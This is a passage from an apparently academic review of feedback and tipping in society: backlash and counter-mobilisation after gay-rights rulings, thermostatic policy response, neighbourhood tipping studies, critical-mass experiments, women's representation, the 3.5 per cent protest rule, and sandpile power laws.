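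Other research mostly agrees. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backlash in survey experiments that showed people evidence against their existing views. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues review further studies, including one in which Wood and Porter found no sign, across 52 issues, that corrections made people more attached to false beliefs.

The same review also cites contrary evidence: fewer Americans thought that homosexual relations should be legal after the Supreme Court's rulings in *Bowers v. Hardwick* and *Lawrence v. Texas*. Bishin and colleagues reply that such changes often seem to be brief. Their definition of backlash excludes brief changes, so a reader who would count a drop lasting several months could reach a different conclusion. A survey taken days after a ruling also cannot show whether hostility develops later. But support for gay rights kept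 rising over the long run, which makes a large and lasting backlash unlikely.

### Organised opposition

Politicians and campaigners can fight a change even if public opinion does not turn against it, which researchers call counter-mobilisation. Bishin and colleagues argue that journalists often mistake this for backlash, and their main example is an election in Iowa.

In April 2009, Iowa's Supreme Court legalised gay marriage, although only about 27 per cent of the state's residents agreed with the ruling. In November 2010, voters removed three of the justices, the first to lose such a vote in the 48 years Iowa had held them. News organisations widely described the result as a backlash, but a defeated candidate for the Republican nomination for governor had launched the campaign against the justices only that August, 16 months after the ruling. Almost all of the campaign's roughly $990,000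 came in six contributions, and only 1 per cent of the money came from within Iowa. By comparison, the Republican who won the governorship that year had nearly 14,000 donors and raised about three-quarters of the money within the state.

The campaign recruited more than 100 pastors to speak against the justices on three Sundays before the election. Because the judicial vote was on the back of the ballot, its advertisements reminded people to turn the ballot over. About 61 per cent of those who voted for governor in 2002 also voted on one of these justices, Michael Streit, compared with about 87 per cent in 2010. From 2002 to 2010, counties with more evangelical Christians had larger increases in voting on the justices and larger falls in support for them.

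A panel study found that support for gay marriage in Iowa rose from 26.8 to 28.7 per cent after the ruling, and it had reached about 36 per cent by March 2011. The justices lost while opinion was moving in favour of their ruling. They most likely lost because the campaign got existing opponents to vote in a contest that many people usually skipped.

The list of donors doesn't explain why about 54 per cent of those voting on the justices voted to remove them, only who paid for the campaign. Many may have been angry without any encouragement. County figures also cannot reveal how individual evangelicals voted. Still, the anger did not last or spread enough to decide the next contest. In 2012, opponents of gay marriage spent more against a fourth justice than they had against each of the first three, and that justice won with 54.5 per cent of the vote.

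Counter-mobilisation can escalate because each side responds to the other. If each side spends 50p for every £1 the other spends, and the first side begins with £100,000, it ends up spending about £133,000 and the other side about £67,000. If each side instead spends £1.20 for every £1, spending grows every round until one side runs out of money. The critical point is where the product of the two response rates equals 1, the same limit as for feedback gain.

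The conflict over gay rights shows how such rounds can look. Bishin and colleagues describe how conservative organisations formed a national campaign in 1996. By the end of that year, 41 states had considered laws against recognising gay marriage. After further defeats, the movement's leaders met in 2003 and formed a coalition that grew to 70 groups and helped put constitutional bans on the ballot in 13 states. Opposing gay rights also helped these organisations raise money, so each gain for gay rights gave them a new reason to appeal to donors. But nobody has measured whether each round led to a larger one. A fight can also escalate while policy and opinion hardly move, if the two sides' efforts cancel out.

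### Overshoot and swings

Negative feedback makes runaway change less likely, but it does not guarantee stability. In the spending example, politicians closed half the gap each year. If they instead changed spending by one and a half times the gap, it would go from £110 billion to £95 billion, then £102.5 billion, then £98.75 billion, swinging above and below the preferred level before settling. If they changed it by more than twice the gap, each swing would be larger than the one before. Delays can have a similar effect, because politicians may still be responding to a demand they have already met.

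British governments overshoot for a different reason. McGann and colleagues estimate that when public opinion is neutral, spending outside defence falls by 0.89 per cent of GDP a year under the Conservatives and rises by 0.63 per cent under Labour. Public opinion only slows these changes. Conservative cuts would stop when opinion had moved two standard deviations towards more spending, which by the estimates above would take cuts of almost 9 per cent of GDP. Voters do not necessarily remove the government before then, because they also care about competence. An advantage of less than two points in perceived competence cancels the electoral effect of a full standard deviation in opinion on spending. When voters do change the government, the new one starts to overshoot in the other direction.

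Dutch parties govern in coalitions, and which party leads makes little measurable difference. Policy follows opinion with a delay of about three years, and swings in opinion are milder. Two countries are too few to show that the electoral system causes the difference, but the comparison suggests that the same kind of public reaction can produce steady adjustment in one political system and long swings in another.

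### Policies that create supporters

Some policies increase public demand for themselves. Research on policy feedback studies how existing programmes affect later politics. People who receive a benefit may vote to protect it, and companies and public employees who provide it may lobby for it. Coggins and colleagues note that Republicans once opposed Social Security, but after it became very popular they stopped opposing it outright and said they would protect it better than Democrats would.

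This positive feedback can be added to the thermostat. Suppose every extra £10 billion of spending wins enough new supporters to raise the public's preferred level by £4 billion. Raising spending from £100 billion to £110 billion then puts it £6 billion above what people want instead of £10 billion, so politicians cut it back more slowly. If the same increase raised the preferred level by more than £10 billion, people would want a further increase, and spending could keep rising.

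Wlezien's estimates suggest that this second case was not typical of American budgets. If new spending had created more demand than it satisfied, net support would have risen after an increase, but it fell for defence and for social programmes as a whole. These estimates mostly capture the response within about a year, though. A pension programme can take decades to build up a large group of people who depend on it, so a policy might provoke thermostatic resistance at first and still become very hard to repeal.

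## The search for racial tipping points in neighbourhoods

In Schelling's account of racial segregation, each white family that leaves a neighbourhood makes the next departure more likely. Economists can test this on tens of thousands of neighbourhoods, because every ten years the American census records who lives in each tract, an area of about 4,000 people. Studies of the same records for 1970 to 2000 have reached opposite conclusions.

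### Mild preferences and extreme results

Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, sets out a simple version of the model. Each white resident has a personal minimum for the white share of the neighbourhood and leaves if the share falls below it. White buyers have first refusal on every home, and non-white buyers take the rest. If F(w) is the proportion of white people who would accept a neighbourhood with a white share of w, the share changes by

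Δw = F(w) − w.

This is Granovetter's crowd again, with staying in place of rioting. In Easterly's illustration the minimums follow a bell curve with an average of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, so a typical white resident accepts a neighbourhood that is a quarter non-white. The tipping point is at about 86 per cent white. Applying the formula repeatedly to neighbourhoods that start slightly above and slightly below it gives these white shares:

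| Round | Starting above | Starting below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88% | 84% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 48% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.4% |

Schelling's model shows how near-total segregation can arise even if hardly anybody wants it. It makes three predictions that can be tested against census data: mixed neighbourhoods should be unstable, segregated ones should be stable, and neighbourhoods on either side of the threshold should move in opposite directions.

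These predictions rely on white residents having fairly similar preferences. If a third of them insist on at least 30 per cent white neighbours, a third on 60 per cent and a third on 90 per cent, neighbourhoods can also settle at one-third or two-thirds white. Such a population has three tipping points, but crossing one replaces only a third of the residents. The basic model also leaves out house prices and assumes that only white people's preferences matter.

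### One curve for the whole country

Easterly studied about 41,000 tracts from 1970 to 2000, a period that should have pushed many of them past a threshold. Their white population grew by 15 per cent, while their non-white population nearly tripled. Drastic change was fairly common, with the white share falling by 50 percentage points or more in almost 10 per cent of tracts.

To test whether neighbourhoods followed Schelling's pattern, Easterly fitted a flexible curve relating each tract's change in white share to its white share in 1970. The curve showed no tipping point between the extremes. White shares fell most in the whitest neighbourhoods, which should be stable under Schelling's model, and rose only in neighbourhoods with very few white residents. Taken literally, the curve would mean that 18 per cent of white people leave as soon as one non-white neighbour arrives, though Easterly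 thinks other causes are more likely.

When the curve could sit higher or lower in each of 202 metropolitan areas, a tipping point appeared in only one, around Johnson City, Tennessee. Population density predicted change much better than income did, and Easterly suggests that the main process was white people moving from cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs.

This is good evidence against Schelling's original model but weaker evidence against tipping in general, for two reasons. The non-white population grew so rapidly that white shares fell almost everywhere, which could hide a threshold that affected how fast they fell. A white share can also fall without any white resident leaving, if non-white families move into new houses.

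A single national curve can also hide jumps in individual cities. Suppose white population growth drops by 12 points at a threshold in every city, but the thresholds are spread evenly from 5 to 20 per cent minority. Averaged over all cities, growth declines gradually, by 0.8 points for each extra point of minority share in that range. Easterly's adjustment for metropolitan areas doesn't solve this, because it shifts the curve up or down without letting it break in a different place in each city.

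### A threshold for each city

Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), allowed each city to have its own threshold in each decade. They counted everyone except non-Hispanic white people as minority residents, and measured the change in a tract's white population as a percentage of its total population at the start of the decade.

Their method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just below and just above a cut-off. Students who narrowly pass an exam for a scholarship, for example, should be much like those who narrowly fail it, so a sudden gap in their later results probably comes from the scholarship. For neighbourhoods the equation is, in outline,

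change in white population = smooth curve in (m − m*) + d if m is above m*,

where m is the minority share at the start and m* is the city's threshold. Tipping implies that d is large and negative.

Each city's threshold was unknown, so the researchers had to estimate it. One of their methods tried every candidate and kept the one that best fitted the data. Their preferred method used the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. Most of the estimated thresholds were between 5 and 20 per cent minority. The table gives results from the preferred method, with standard errors in brackets.

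| Decade | Average threshold | Jump in white population growth | Jump in rents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970s | 11.9% | −12.1 points (2.7) | −1.5%, not significant |
| 1980s | 13.5% | −13.6 points (2.0) | −0.6%, not significant |
| 1990s | 14.5% | −7.3 points (1.5) | −0.6%, not significant |

Chicago in the 1970s showed a dramatic break at the estimated threshold of 5.7 per cent. Tracts below it gained white residents on average, while those just above it lost many. Pittsburgh in the 1980s was an exception, with a smooth V-shaped relationship and no visible break.

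Thresholds were also higher in cities where white people expressed more tolerant views in surveys. The estimates imply a threshold about 7.5 points higher in San Diego than in Memphis, other things being equal. This pattern supports the view that the thresholds reflect preferences, since there is no obvious reason for random statistical breaks to vary with racial attitudes.

The drop in white population growth above the threshold did not always mean that white residents were leaving. In the quarter of tracts with the least open land, white growth in the 1990s was 4.7 percentage points lower above the threshold and minority growth was 4.7 points higher, so minority residents replaced white residents. In the other tracts, white growth was 6.1 points lower but minority growth was only 2.4 points higher, so the total population grew more slowly. New housing in those tracts had gone mostly to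 white families when the minority share was below the threshold, and construction dropped sharply above it.

### Finding breaks that aren't there

Searching for a threshold can turn up one that doesn't exist. Suppose a city has no threshold, and a researcher tests 50 possible ones with a test that wrongly reports a break 5 per cent of the time. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false break would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Tests of nearby thresholds use much of the same data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5 per cent.

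Card and colleagues guarded against chance breaks by randomly splitting the tracts in each city, using two-thirds to find the threshold and the remaining third to measure the jump. A break that exists only by chance in the first group is unlikely to appear at the same place in the second.

The split does not prevent a steep but continuous relationship from being mistaken for a jump. Both groups would show the same steep stretch, and if the fitted curve is too stiff to follow it, the estimated jump will include part of the slope. Card and colleagues say they would count a steep slope near the threshold as evidence of tipping, because differences between neighbourhoods within a city would blur a true jump. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They acknowledged in later work that their procedure typically finds a candidate threshold even in a city that isn't tipping.

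Kasy (2015), in *Non-parametric inference on the number of equilibria*, objects to looking for a jump. Kasy argues that when people differ and the data cover only ten years, tipping should appear as several levels of minority share at which a neighbourhood's share would, on average, not change. A tipping point between two stable levels would make three. Using Card and colleagues' data, Kasy estimated the number of such levels in 13 large metropolitan areas over three decades, separately for tracts with relatively small, typical and large changes in minority share. In 115 of the 117 estimates, the data were compatible with one level or none, and the two exceptions are no more than would be expected by chance. However, minority shares were rising almost everywhere. This can push the curve relating the change in minority share to its starting level entirely above zero and hide such levels, much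 as in Easterly's test.

### A ridge or a plateau

In Schelling's model, any disturbance pushes a mixed neighbourhood towards becoming all white or all minority. *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) proposes instead that a mixed neighbourhood can be stable until its minority share passes a tipping point. This can happen if some white families value a particular neighbourhood, perhaps because they work nearby, and so stay when a few minority families arrive.

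Neighbourhoods just below the threshold should lose their minority residents and become all white if they sit on a ridge, but stay mixed if they sit on a plateau. Card and colleagues took tracts within three percentage points of their city's 1970 threshold and followed them until 2000. No more than a fifth of those on either side lost minority residents overall, and almost none lost more than half. By 1980, the tracts that began below the threshold had gained minority residents faster than those that began above it.

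Tipping is therefore one-sided at most. This matters for housing policy because, if mixed neighbourhoods were unstable in both directions, a city trying to keep them mixed would have to counteract the market indefinitely. The result also weakens part of Easterly's argument, because a very white neighbourhood within a range of stable mixes can gain minority residents without contradicting the model.

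Tracts below the threshold were not very stable. By 1980, 60 per cent of those just below the 1970 threshold had crossed it. Tracts above it did not tip very quickly, since the minority share in the typical tract just above the threshold had hardly changed after ten years. Card and colleagues attribute the crossings to random shocks, but a general rise in minority population would also carry most tracts across any threshold.

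### Moving out or moving in

Davis, Easton and Thies (2024), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, re-examined the jumps reported in 2008 and attributed them to white people moving into suburbs. In Chicago, the apparent break came largely from white families moving into thinly populated suburban tracts that already had few minority residents.

They made two changes to the national analysis. First, they replaced the single curve fitted to all tracts with straight lines fitted to tracts near the threshold, now the preferred method for regression discontinuity. The jumps for the 1980s and 1990s were then no longer statistically significant, although the estimates were imprecise. Second, they left out tracts whose total population had grown by more than 60 per cent. They reasoned that because the tipping model is about white residents leaving, removing fast-growing tracts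 should not affect it. With both changes, every jump that had been significant became a precisely estimated zero.

The second change, leaving out tracts that grew quickly, could remove a real effect of race on where people settle, since a tract may have grown partly because it was below the threshold and white buyers were willing to move there. Even so, white families choosing the whitest new suburbs is a different process from residents leaving an existing neighbourhood one after another. Those families' choices could also explain why the estimated thresholds vary with racial attitudes.

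Davis and colleagues found that neighbourhoods can change drastically, but mainly at the boundaries between clusters of mostly white and mostly minority tracts. The more drastic the change, the more it was concentrated there. Card and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that tipping was at least as strong far from existing minority areas. If Davis and colleagues are right, residents respond to nearby neighbourhoods as well as their own, so a threshold based on one tract's minority share leaves out part of what they respond to.

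### Swedish cities and Los Angeles schools

Tests outside the United States have given mixed results. Böhlmark and Willén (2017), in *Tipping and the effects of segregation*, applied the 2008 method to Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö. In neighbourhoods where non-Western immigrants made up just over 18 per cent of residents in 1990, growth in the native population over the next decade was more than 16 points lower than in neighbourhoods just below that level. The study found no such effect for Western immigrants. The neighbourhoods above the threshold did not become all-immigrant during the decade.

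Aldén, Hammarstedt and Neuman (2015), in *Ethnic Segregation, Tipping Behavior, and Native Residential Mobility*, also found a break in Sweden and attributed it to natives both leaving and avoiding the area. A Dutch study that Böhlmark and Willén cite found no tipping. The Swedish jump is large, but the American jumps did not survive the exclusion of fast-growing neighbourhoods, and it is an open question whether the Swedish one would.

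Another approach is to estimate people's preferences first and then calculate the threshold they would produce. Blair (2017), in *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points*, did this for American tracts and found that the average tipping point rose from 15 per cent minority in 1970 to 42 per cent in 2010. Such a large change makes the threshold hard to use for prediction. The differences between cities also came to depend less on white residents' racial attitudes and more on the alternatives available to them.

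Caetano and Maheshri (2017), in *School segregation and the identification of tipping behavior*, estimated what parents in Los Angeles wanted in their children's classmates and simulated where each school was heading. Only some schools had a tipping point, and its level varied widely. The estimated share of schools with one rose from 53 per cent in the 2011 draft, *School Segregation and the Identification of Tipping Points*, to over 60 per cent in the 2012 draft. The final study covered 1995 to 2012, and many schools had still not settled by the end of that period.

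Change was also slow in the American tracts and the Swedish neighbourhoods. At most, the evidence supports a local threshold in some places, past which white or native growth is lower, and the American part of that evidence is now in serious doubt. None of it shows the rapid and complete sorting in Schelling's model. Demographic change can also outweigh the feedback. In *Explaining Recent Trends in US School Segregation*, Caetano and Maheshri report that Hispanic immigration was the biggest cause of segregation between 2002 and 2018, although parents' reactions to one another could in principle have far outweighed every other cause.

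## Critical-mass thresholds in conventions, institutions and protest

Economists studying American neighbourhoods had to search census data for critical levels that may not exist, whereas laboratory researchers can calculate a critical level first and then place groups on either side of it. Most such work concerns critical mass, the share of a group whose commitment is enough to bring over the rest. The best evidence that human behaviour can tip comes from a laboratory game of this kind. Writers have also claimed, on much weaker evidence, critical masses of about 30 per cent for women in parliaments and boardrooms and 3.5 per cent for protest movements.

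### Naming a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a man or woman. In each round, the computer paired people at random and both typed a name for the face. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but they did not know the group's size or who their next partner would be. According to the paper's supplementary materials (2018), a match earned each player 10 cents and a mismatch cost them 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero.

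Every group soon settled on a single name. Once all but at most two players were using it, confederates working for the researchers began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. The ten groups formed five pairs of equal-sized groups. Confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members in one group of each pair and 25 to 31 per cent in the other.

All five smaller minorities failed, with an average of only 6 per cent of the other players using the new name in the last round and earlier converts back to using the old one. The five larger minorities all succeeded. Those that made up 25 to 27 per cent of their group converted between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players, and one of 31 per cent converted everybody. In one pair, the group that changed had just one more confederate than the group that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of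 its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, which in a group of 24 is the difference between five confederates and six.

This experiment provides much stronger evidence than any historical episode can. The researchers set the size of the minority, predicted the critical level beforehand and repeated the test. If the size of the minority made no difference, all five successes would fall in the five groups with the largest minorities only once in 252 times. Still, there were only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, so the results cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a very steep rise. The confederates also never stopped using the new name, so the experiment did not test whether it would have lasted without them. It probably would have, since anyone who went back to the old name would by then have lost money.

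The extra confederate was a small push, but the five already there were a substantial one. A quarter of a country's population permanently committed to the same change would be an enormous movement.

### Why 25 per cent is not a constant

The prediction comes from a model in which people meet in random pairs. The speaker in each pair uses the name they have heard most often in their last 12 turns as listener. This rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the real players' choices.

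A simplified version shows where the critical level comes from. Write C for the share of committed people and x for the share of the whole group using the new name. If each remembered name is a random draw from the names now in use, the group settles where

x = C + (1 − C) · G(x),

and G(x) is the chance that the new name makes up most of 12 such draws, with ties split evenly. This is Granovetter's crowd with a committed minority added. The formula gives these results for a group that starts with the old name:

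| Committed share | Others using the new name | Feedback gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.29 |
| 22% | 3.0% | 0.46 |
| 24% | 7.4% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 100% | none, as everyone has switched |

The critical level is 24.2 per cent, the same as in Centola and colleagues' simulations of large populations. It is well below half because players have short memories. Even when most people use the old name, a player will sometimes happen to meet several users of the new one in a row and switch. Each switch makes others more likely to switch, and just above 24 per cent the process becomes self-sustaining. Below that level, the minority wins over very few people.

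The critical mass in the simulations depended on how many past meetings people remembered. A minority of just over 10 per cent was enough when they remembered four, but it took 40 per cent when they remembered 100. Population size hardly mattered between 20 and 100,000 people, except that in small groups each additional person changes the percentage noticeably. In a group of 20, one more person raises the minority from 20 to 25 per cent. Time mattered more, since in simulations as short as the real games, which lasted about 45 rounds on average, the threshold blurred across a range of roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

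Nobody in the experiment was attached to the old convention, either. The names were arbitrary and paid the same, and the old one had lasted only as long as a game. In the simulations, the critical mass falls below 10 per cent if people value the new name twice as much as the old. Centola and colleagues write that people with a bias towards the old convention would require "only marginally larger" minorities. But if people value the old name twice as much, the formula above gives a critical level of about 43 per cent, which is more than a marginal increase. The researchers do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

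### When people prefer one option

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gave people a reason to care which option became the norm. The 1,020 participants were students in San Diego, split into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then the computer switched people's rewards one by one until everyone earned more by choosing green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was largest for those whose colour was rare, so the first people to choose green lost the most.

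The critical level follows from the payments. If b is the extra reward for choosing the colour one prefers and p is the maximum penalty, the incentives for someone who does not expect to influence others reverse when the share choosing green reaches

0.5 − 0.5 · b/p.

The critical level is 30 per cent when the reward is 40 per cent of the penalty, and 43 per cent when the reward is only 14 per cent of the penalty. The researchers predicted that groups would switch if the level was below about 35 per cent. They tested several levels, and for one of them they also tested ways of encouraging change.

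| Condition | Critical level | Groups that switched to green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher reward | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of what players prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| News of preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
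| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. In the baseline groups, everybody eventually preferred green and knew that others' preferences were changing too, yet all six groups stayed with blue. When players could choose the penalty themselves, they tended to raise it over time, which made change harder.

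The lower rows of the table are harder to explain with a single critical level. All of those groups had a level of 43 per cent, but between one and five of the six groups in each condition switched, depending on what people expected others to do. With so few groups, smaller differences such as three against four mean nothing, but the contrast between the poll and faster news is larger. Learning that others privately wanted green helped groups switch, whereas quickly seeing that most people still chose blue seems to have discouraged the first few from trying.

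Students who were more inclined to take risks and stand out were more likely to switch first, and most of those who did would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. This experiment is closer to real social change than the naming game in that its instigators were ordinary participants, not confederates following instructions.

### An average of 25 per cent

In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) looked for a common critical mass across simulations, experiments and records of real behaviour. In 86 results from 13 papers, the average critical mass was 24 per cent of the population in models and 27 per cent in empirical work, within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. They describe 25 per cent as a helpful target for policymakers but add that the threshold depends on context and that some populations may not tip at all.

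Their evidence for a common value is weaker than it looks. They defined the tipping point as the share of people who had adopted when adoption was accelerating fastest, and every S-shaped curve has such a moment. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve from no adoption to full adoption, it always falls at (3 − √3)/6, or about 21 per cent. On the Bass curve in the first section, which has no tipping point, it falls at 19 per cent. Because the method finds a tipping point at around a fifth of the population even in ordinary growth, it can't show that a population tipped.

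Everall and colleagues counted a case as tipping only if a minority grew into a majority, but smooth growth also passes that test. They call their measure a useful first approximation that needs further criteria and recommend repeating the analysis with other definitions. Their average also includes the experiments by Centola and colleagues and by Andreoni and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm those results.

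### Thirty per cent of a parliament

The figure of 30 per cent comes from research on women in organisations. In 1977 Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied a large American corporation, divided groups into four types. A uniform group has members of only one kind. In a skewed group, the minority is at most about 15 per cent, and the majority treats them as tokens, or representatives of their whole kind. In a tilted group, the minority is roughly 15 to 40 per cent, and its members can form alliances and begin to influence the group's culture. A balanced group is nearer to half and half. Kanter described gradual change as the minority grows and never used the term "critical mass".

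Dahlerup (1988), in *From a Small to a Large Minority: Women in Scandinavian Politics*, examined whether women in politics had reached a critical mass. At the time, women held between a quarter and a third of the seats in Nordic parliaments. Dahlerup drew on interviews with 28 women politicians and on surveys of parties, councillors and voters. Open resistance to women in politics had almost disappeared, and the social conventions of political life had softened, but Dahlerup could not identify a turning point at 30 per cent or anywhere else. Attitudes outside parliament had changed during the same years, and the data could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of women's growing numbers. The few local councils with a majority of women had not changed politics fundamentally either.

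Dahlerup proposed looking instead for "critical acts", actions by a minority that make further change easier. Norway's Labour Party, for example, adopted quotas for its internal bodies in 1981 and for its election lists in 1983, and by 1985 women made up 42 per cent of its members of parliament. This is a positive feedback, since women with influence in the party used that influence to bring in more women. But it worked through a deliberate rule, which determined minorities of various sizes could win.

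Later readers often thought Dahlerup had argued for the 30 per cent threshold. In *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation* (2008), Childs and Krook found that scholars had frequently misinterpreted both Dahlerup and Kanter. Outside scholarship, the United Nations Economic and Social Council endorsed a target of 30 per cent women in decision-making positions in 1990, and 30 per cent became the most common quota for election candidates. In an essay in *Do Women Represent Women?* (2006), Dahlerup suggests that the story of a critical mass influenced these choices more than any experience of one.

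In the same collection, Sandra Grey analysed New Zealand's parliamentary debates on child care, pay equity and parental leave from 1970 onwards. Debate on issues such as child care increased after 1984, when women passed about 15 per cent of members and ceased to be a token group. After they reached about 30 per cent, male politicians expressed more hostility to feminism, and women claimed less often to speak for women. Grey found no single critical mass, and the changes also depended on which party was in power. Childs and Krook conclude from the wider research that there is no universal relation between the number of women in a legislature and the laws it passes. Women sometimes achieve more as a small minority, because larger numbers can provoke a backlash or free individual women to work on other subjects.

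The most favourable evidence for a critical mass comes from *Point break* (Funk, Paul and Philips, 2021), which used machine learning to relate the share of women in national legislatures to government spending. The data covered nearly 150 countries, according to CU Boulder's *Women politicians drive spending on education and health care*. As the share of women rose from about 15 to 35 per cent, health spending rose from about 6.4 to just over 6.7 per cent of GDP and then levelled off. Education spending began to rise at about 20 per cent women and flattened above 40 per cent. Defence spending fell until women held about 35 per cent of seats.

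These results suggest that the relation is not linear, but the change is spread over about twenty percentage points, with no jump at 30. Within that range, health spending changes by roughly 0.015 per cent of GDP for each additional percentage point of women. The researchers allowed for unemployment, democracy and women's life expectancy, but countries that elect more women may still differ in other ways that affect their budgets. Their method splits the data at cut-off points, which makes it good at finding bends and plateaus but may exaggerate them. They also did not test whether more spending leads to more women in parliament, which would have to happen for the change to be self-reinforcing.

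Evidence on company boards has similar limits. In 2013 Joecks, Pull and Vetter reported on 151 listed German companies from 2000 to 2005. Companies with a few women on the board performed worse than those with none, and only companies whose boards were at least about 30 per cent women, or around three members, performed better. This U-shaped relation in observational data does not show that adding a third woman sets off a change that continues by itself.

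### The 3.5 per cent rule

Claims about protest use a much lower threshold. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part at its peak. Journalists and activists turned this into the 3.5 per cent rule.

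Few campaigns become that large, so the rule rests on a small number of cases. If 15 out of 15 such campaigns had succeeded, for instance, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent. In 2020, Chenoweth acknowledged two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain, where the movement that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population had taken part at its peak. Chenoweth described the figure as a rule of thumb based on past movements, and noted that most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it.

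Even if the 3.5 per cent rule had no exceptions, it would not identify a tipping point. A tipping point would require campaigns just above 3.5 per cent to do much better than similar campaigns just below it, and a perfect record above the line does not establish this. The cause may also run the other way. People facing a dangerous police force have good reason to wait until the government looks weak, so a huge crowd may be a sign that soldiers, officials and business owners have already begun to desert the government. Persuading the same number of people to march while the government is secure might achieve much less.

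Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump cited the 3.5 per cent rule in 2025. That share of the US population is about 12 million people, and estimates for the largest protests that year, in October, ranged from about 5 to 7 million. But the rule is based on campaigns that mostly tried to remove a regime or an occupying power, whereas the marchers mostly wanted to change policy and restrain an elected president. The rule therefore gives little reason to expect that 12 million marchers would succeed where 10 million would fail.

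The 3.5 per cent also measures something different from the 25 per cent in the naming game. It counts people who turned out at a campaign's peak, and many campaigns had far more sympathisers who stayed at home, while the confederates were the only supporters the new name had at the start. Neither figure can therefore confirm or contradict the other.

### What the cases with a clear threshold share

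Thresholds are clearest where people gain by doing what others do. In both experiments, a player who acted differently lost money at once. A member of parliament who speaks up for child care does not usually lose anything merely because few colleagues do the same, although party discipline can have that effect. In the formula from the blue and green game, if the reward for following one's own preference is as large as the penalty for standing out, the critical level falls to zero and people do what they prefer. Thresholds therefore need preferences that are weak compared with the benefit of matching, even if everybody shares those preferences, as in that game.

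People must also be able to see what others do, or at least find out when they meet. The experiment with faster news suggests that this does not always promote change. People can see when a new norm is winning, but most of the time they see that the old one is still in force.

Preferences and costs vary much more outside the laboratory. In *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) modelled the spread of environmentally friendly habits among people who care to different degrees about fairness. In their model, the same intervention can tip the population, have little effect or provoke a backlash, depending on how these attitudes are distributed and how much the habit costs.

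In the naming model, a shared preference for a new name makes each committed person more effective, but it cannot start the change by itself. If everybody liked the new name twice as much as the old one but nobody had yet used it, nobody would switch, because players choose only among names they have heard.

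## Power laws as evidence of cascades

Some researchers have used the sizes of past events to argue that a society is close to a critical level. Most wars, strikes and online cascades are small, but a few are enormous, and their sizes often seem to follow a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. A well-known sandpile model also produces power laws, because the pile stays in a critical state where one more grain can start an avalanche of almost any size. These researchers infer that society is in such a state too, so a small push could set off a very large change at any time.

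If societies behave like sandpiles, small pushes deserve more attention than threshold models suggest. In those models, a population settles where each change directly triggers fewer than one further change on average, but a sandpile settles where that average is almost exactly one.

### How the sandpile works

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published the sandpile model in 1987. A computer drops grains one at a time onto random squares of a grid. A square with four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. If this gives a neighbour its fourth grain, the neighbour topples too, and the avalanche continues until no square has more than three. Grains that topple over the edge leave the pile. The computer drops the next grain only after the avalanche has stopped.

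Suppose every square of a three-by-three grid holds three grains. A grain dropped on the centre causes ten topplings, and 12 grains fall off the edge. The centre is then empty, so another grain dropped there causes no topplings.

A large sandpile that starts empty grows until grains leave it, on average, as fast as they arrive. While the pile is low, each toppling causes less than one further toppling on average, so avalanches stay small and sand builds up. If the pile gets too high, large avalanches carry the extra sand away. The pile therefore stays close to the point where each toppling causes one more on average. This is self-organized criticality, in which a slow input brings a system to its critical point and keeps it there without anyone adjusting it. Granovetter's crowd of 100 also had a gain of 1, but only because he gave each person exactly the right threshold.

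Once the pile has reached this state, most grains cause little or no toppling, a few cause avalanches that cross the grid, and avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law. Real piles follow this pattern less reliably. In experiments with rice, the result depended on the type of rice, as the sociologist Michael Biggs notes in *Strikes as Forest Fires* (2005).

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

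For events above some minimum size xmin, a power law means that

share of events of size x or more = (x / xmin)^(−(α − 1)).

The larger the exponent α, the rarer large events are. If α is 2, half of the events that reach any given size also reach twice that size. The formula gives a straight line on logarithmic scales, so researchers have often plotted their data this way and looked for one.

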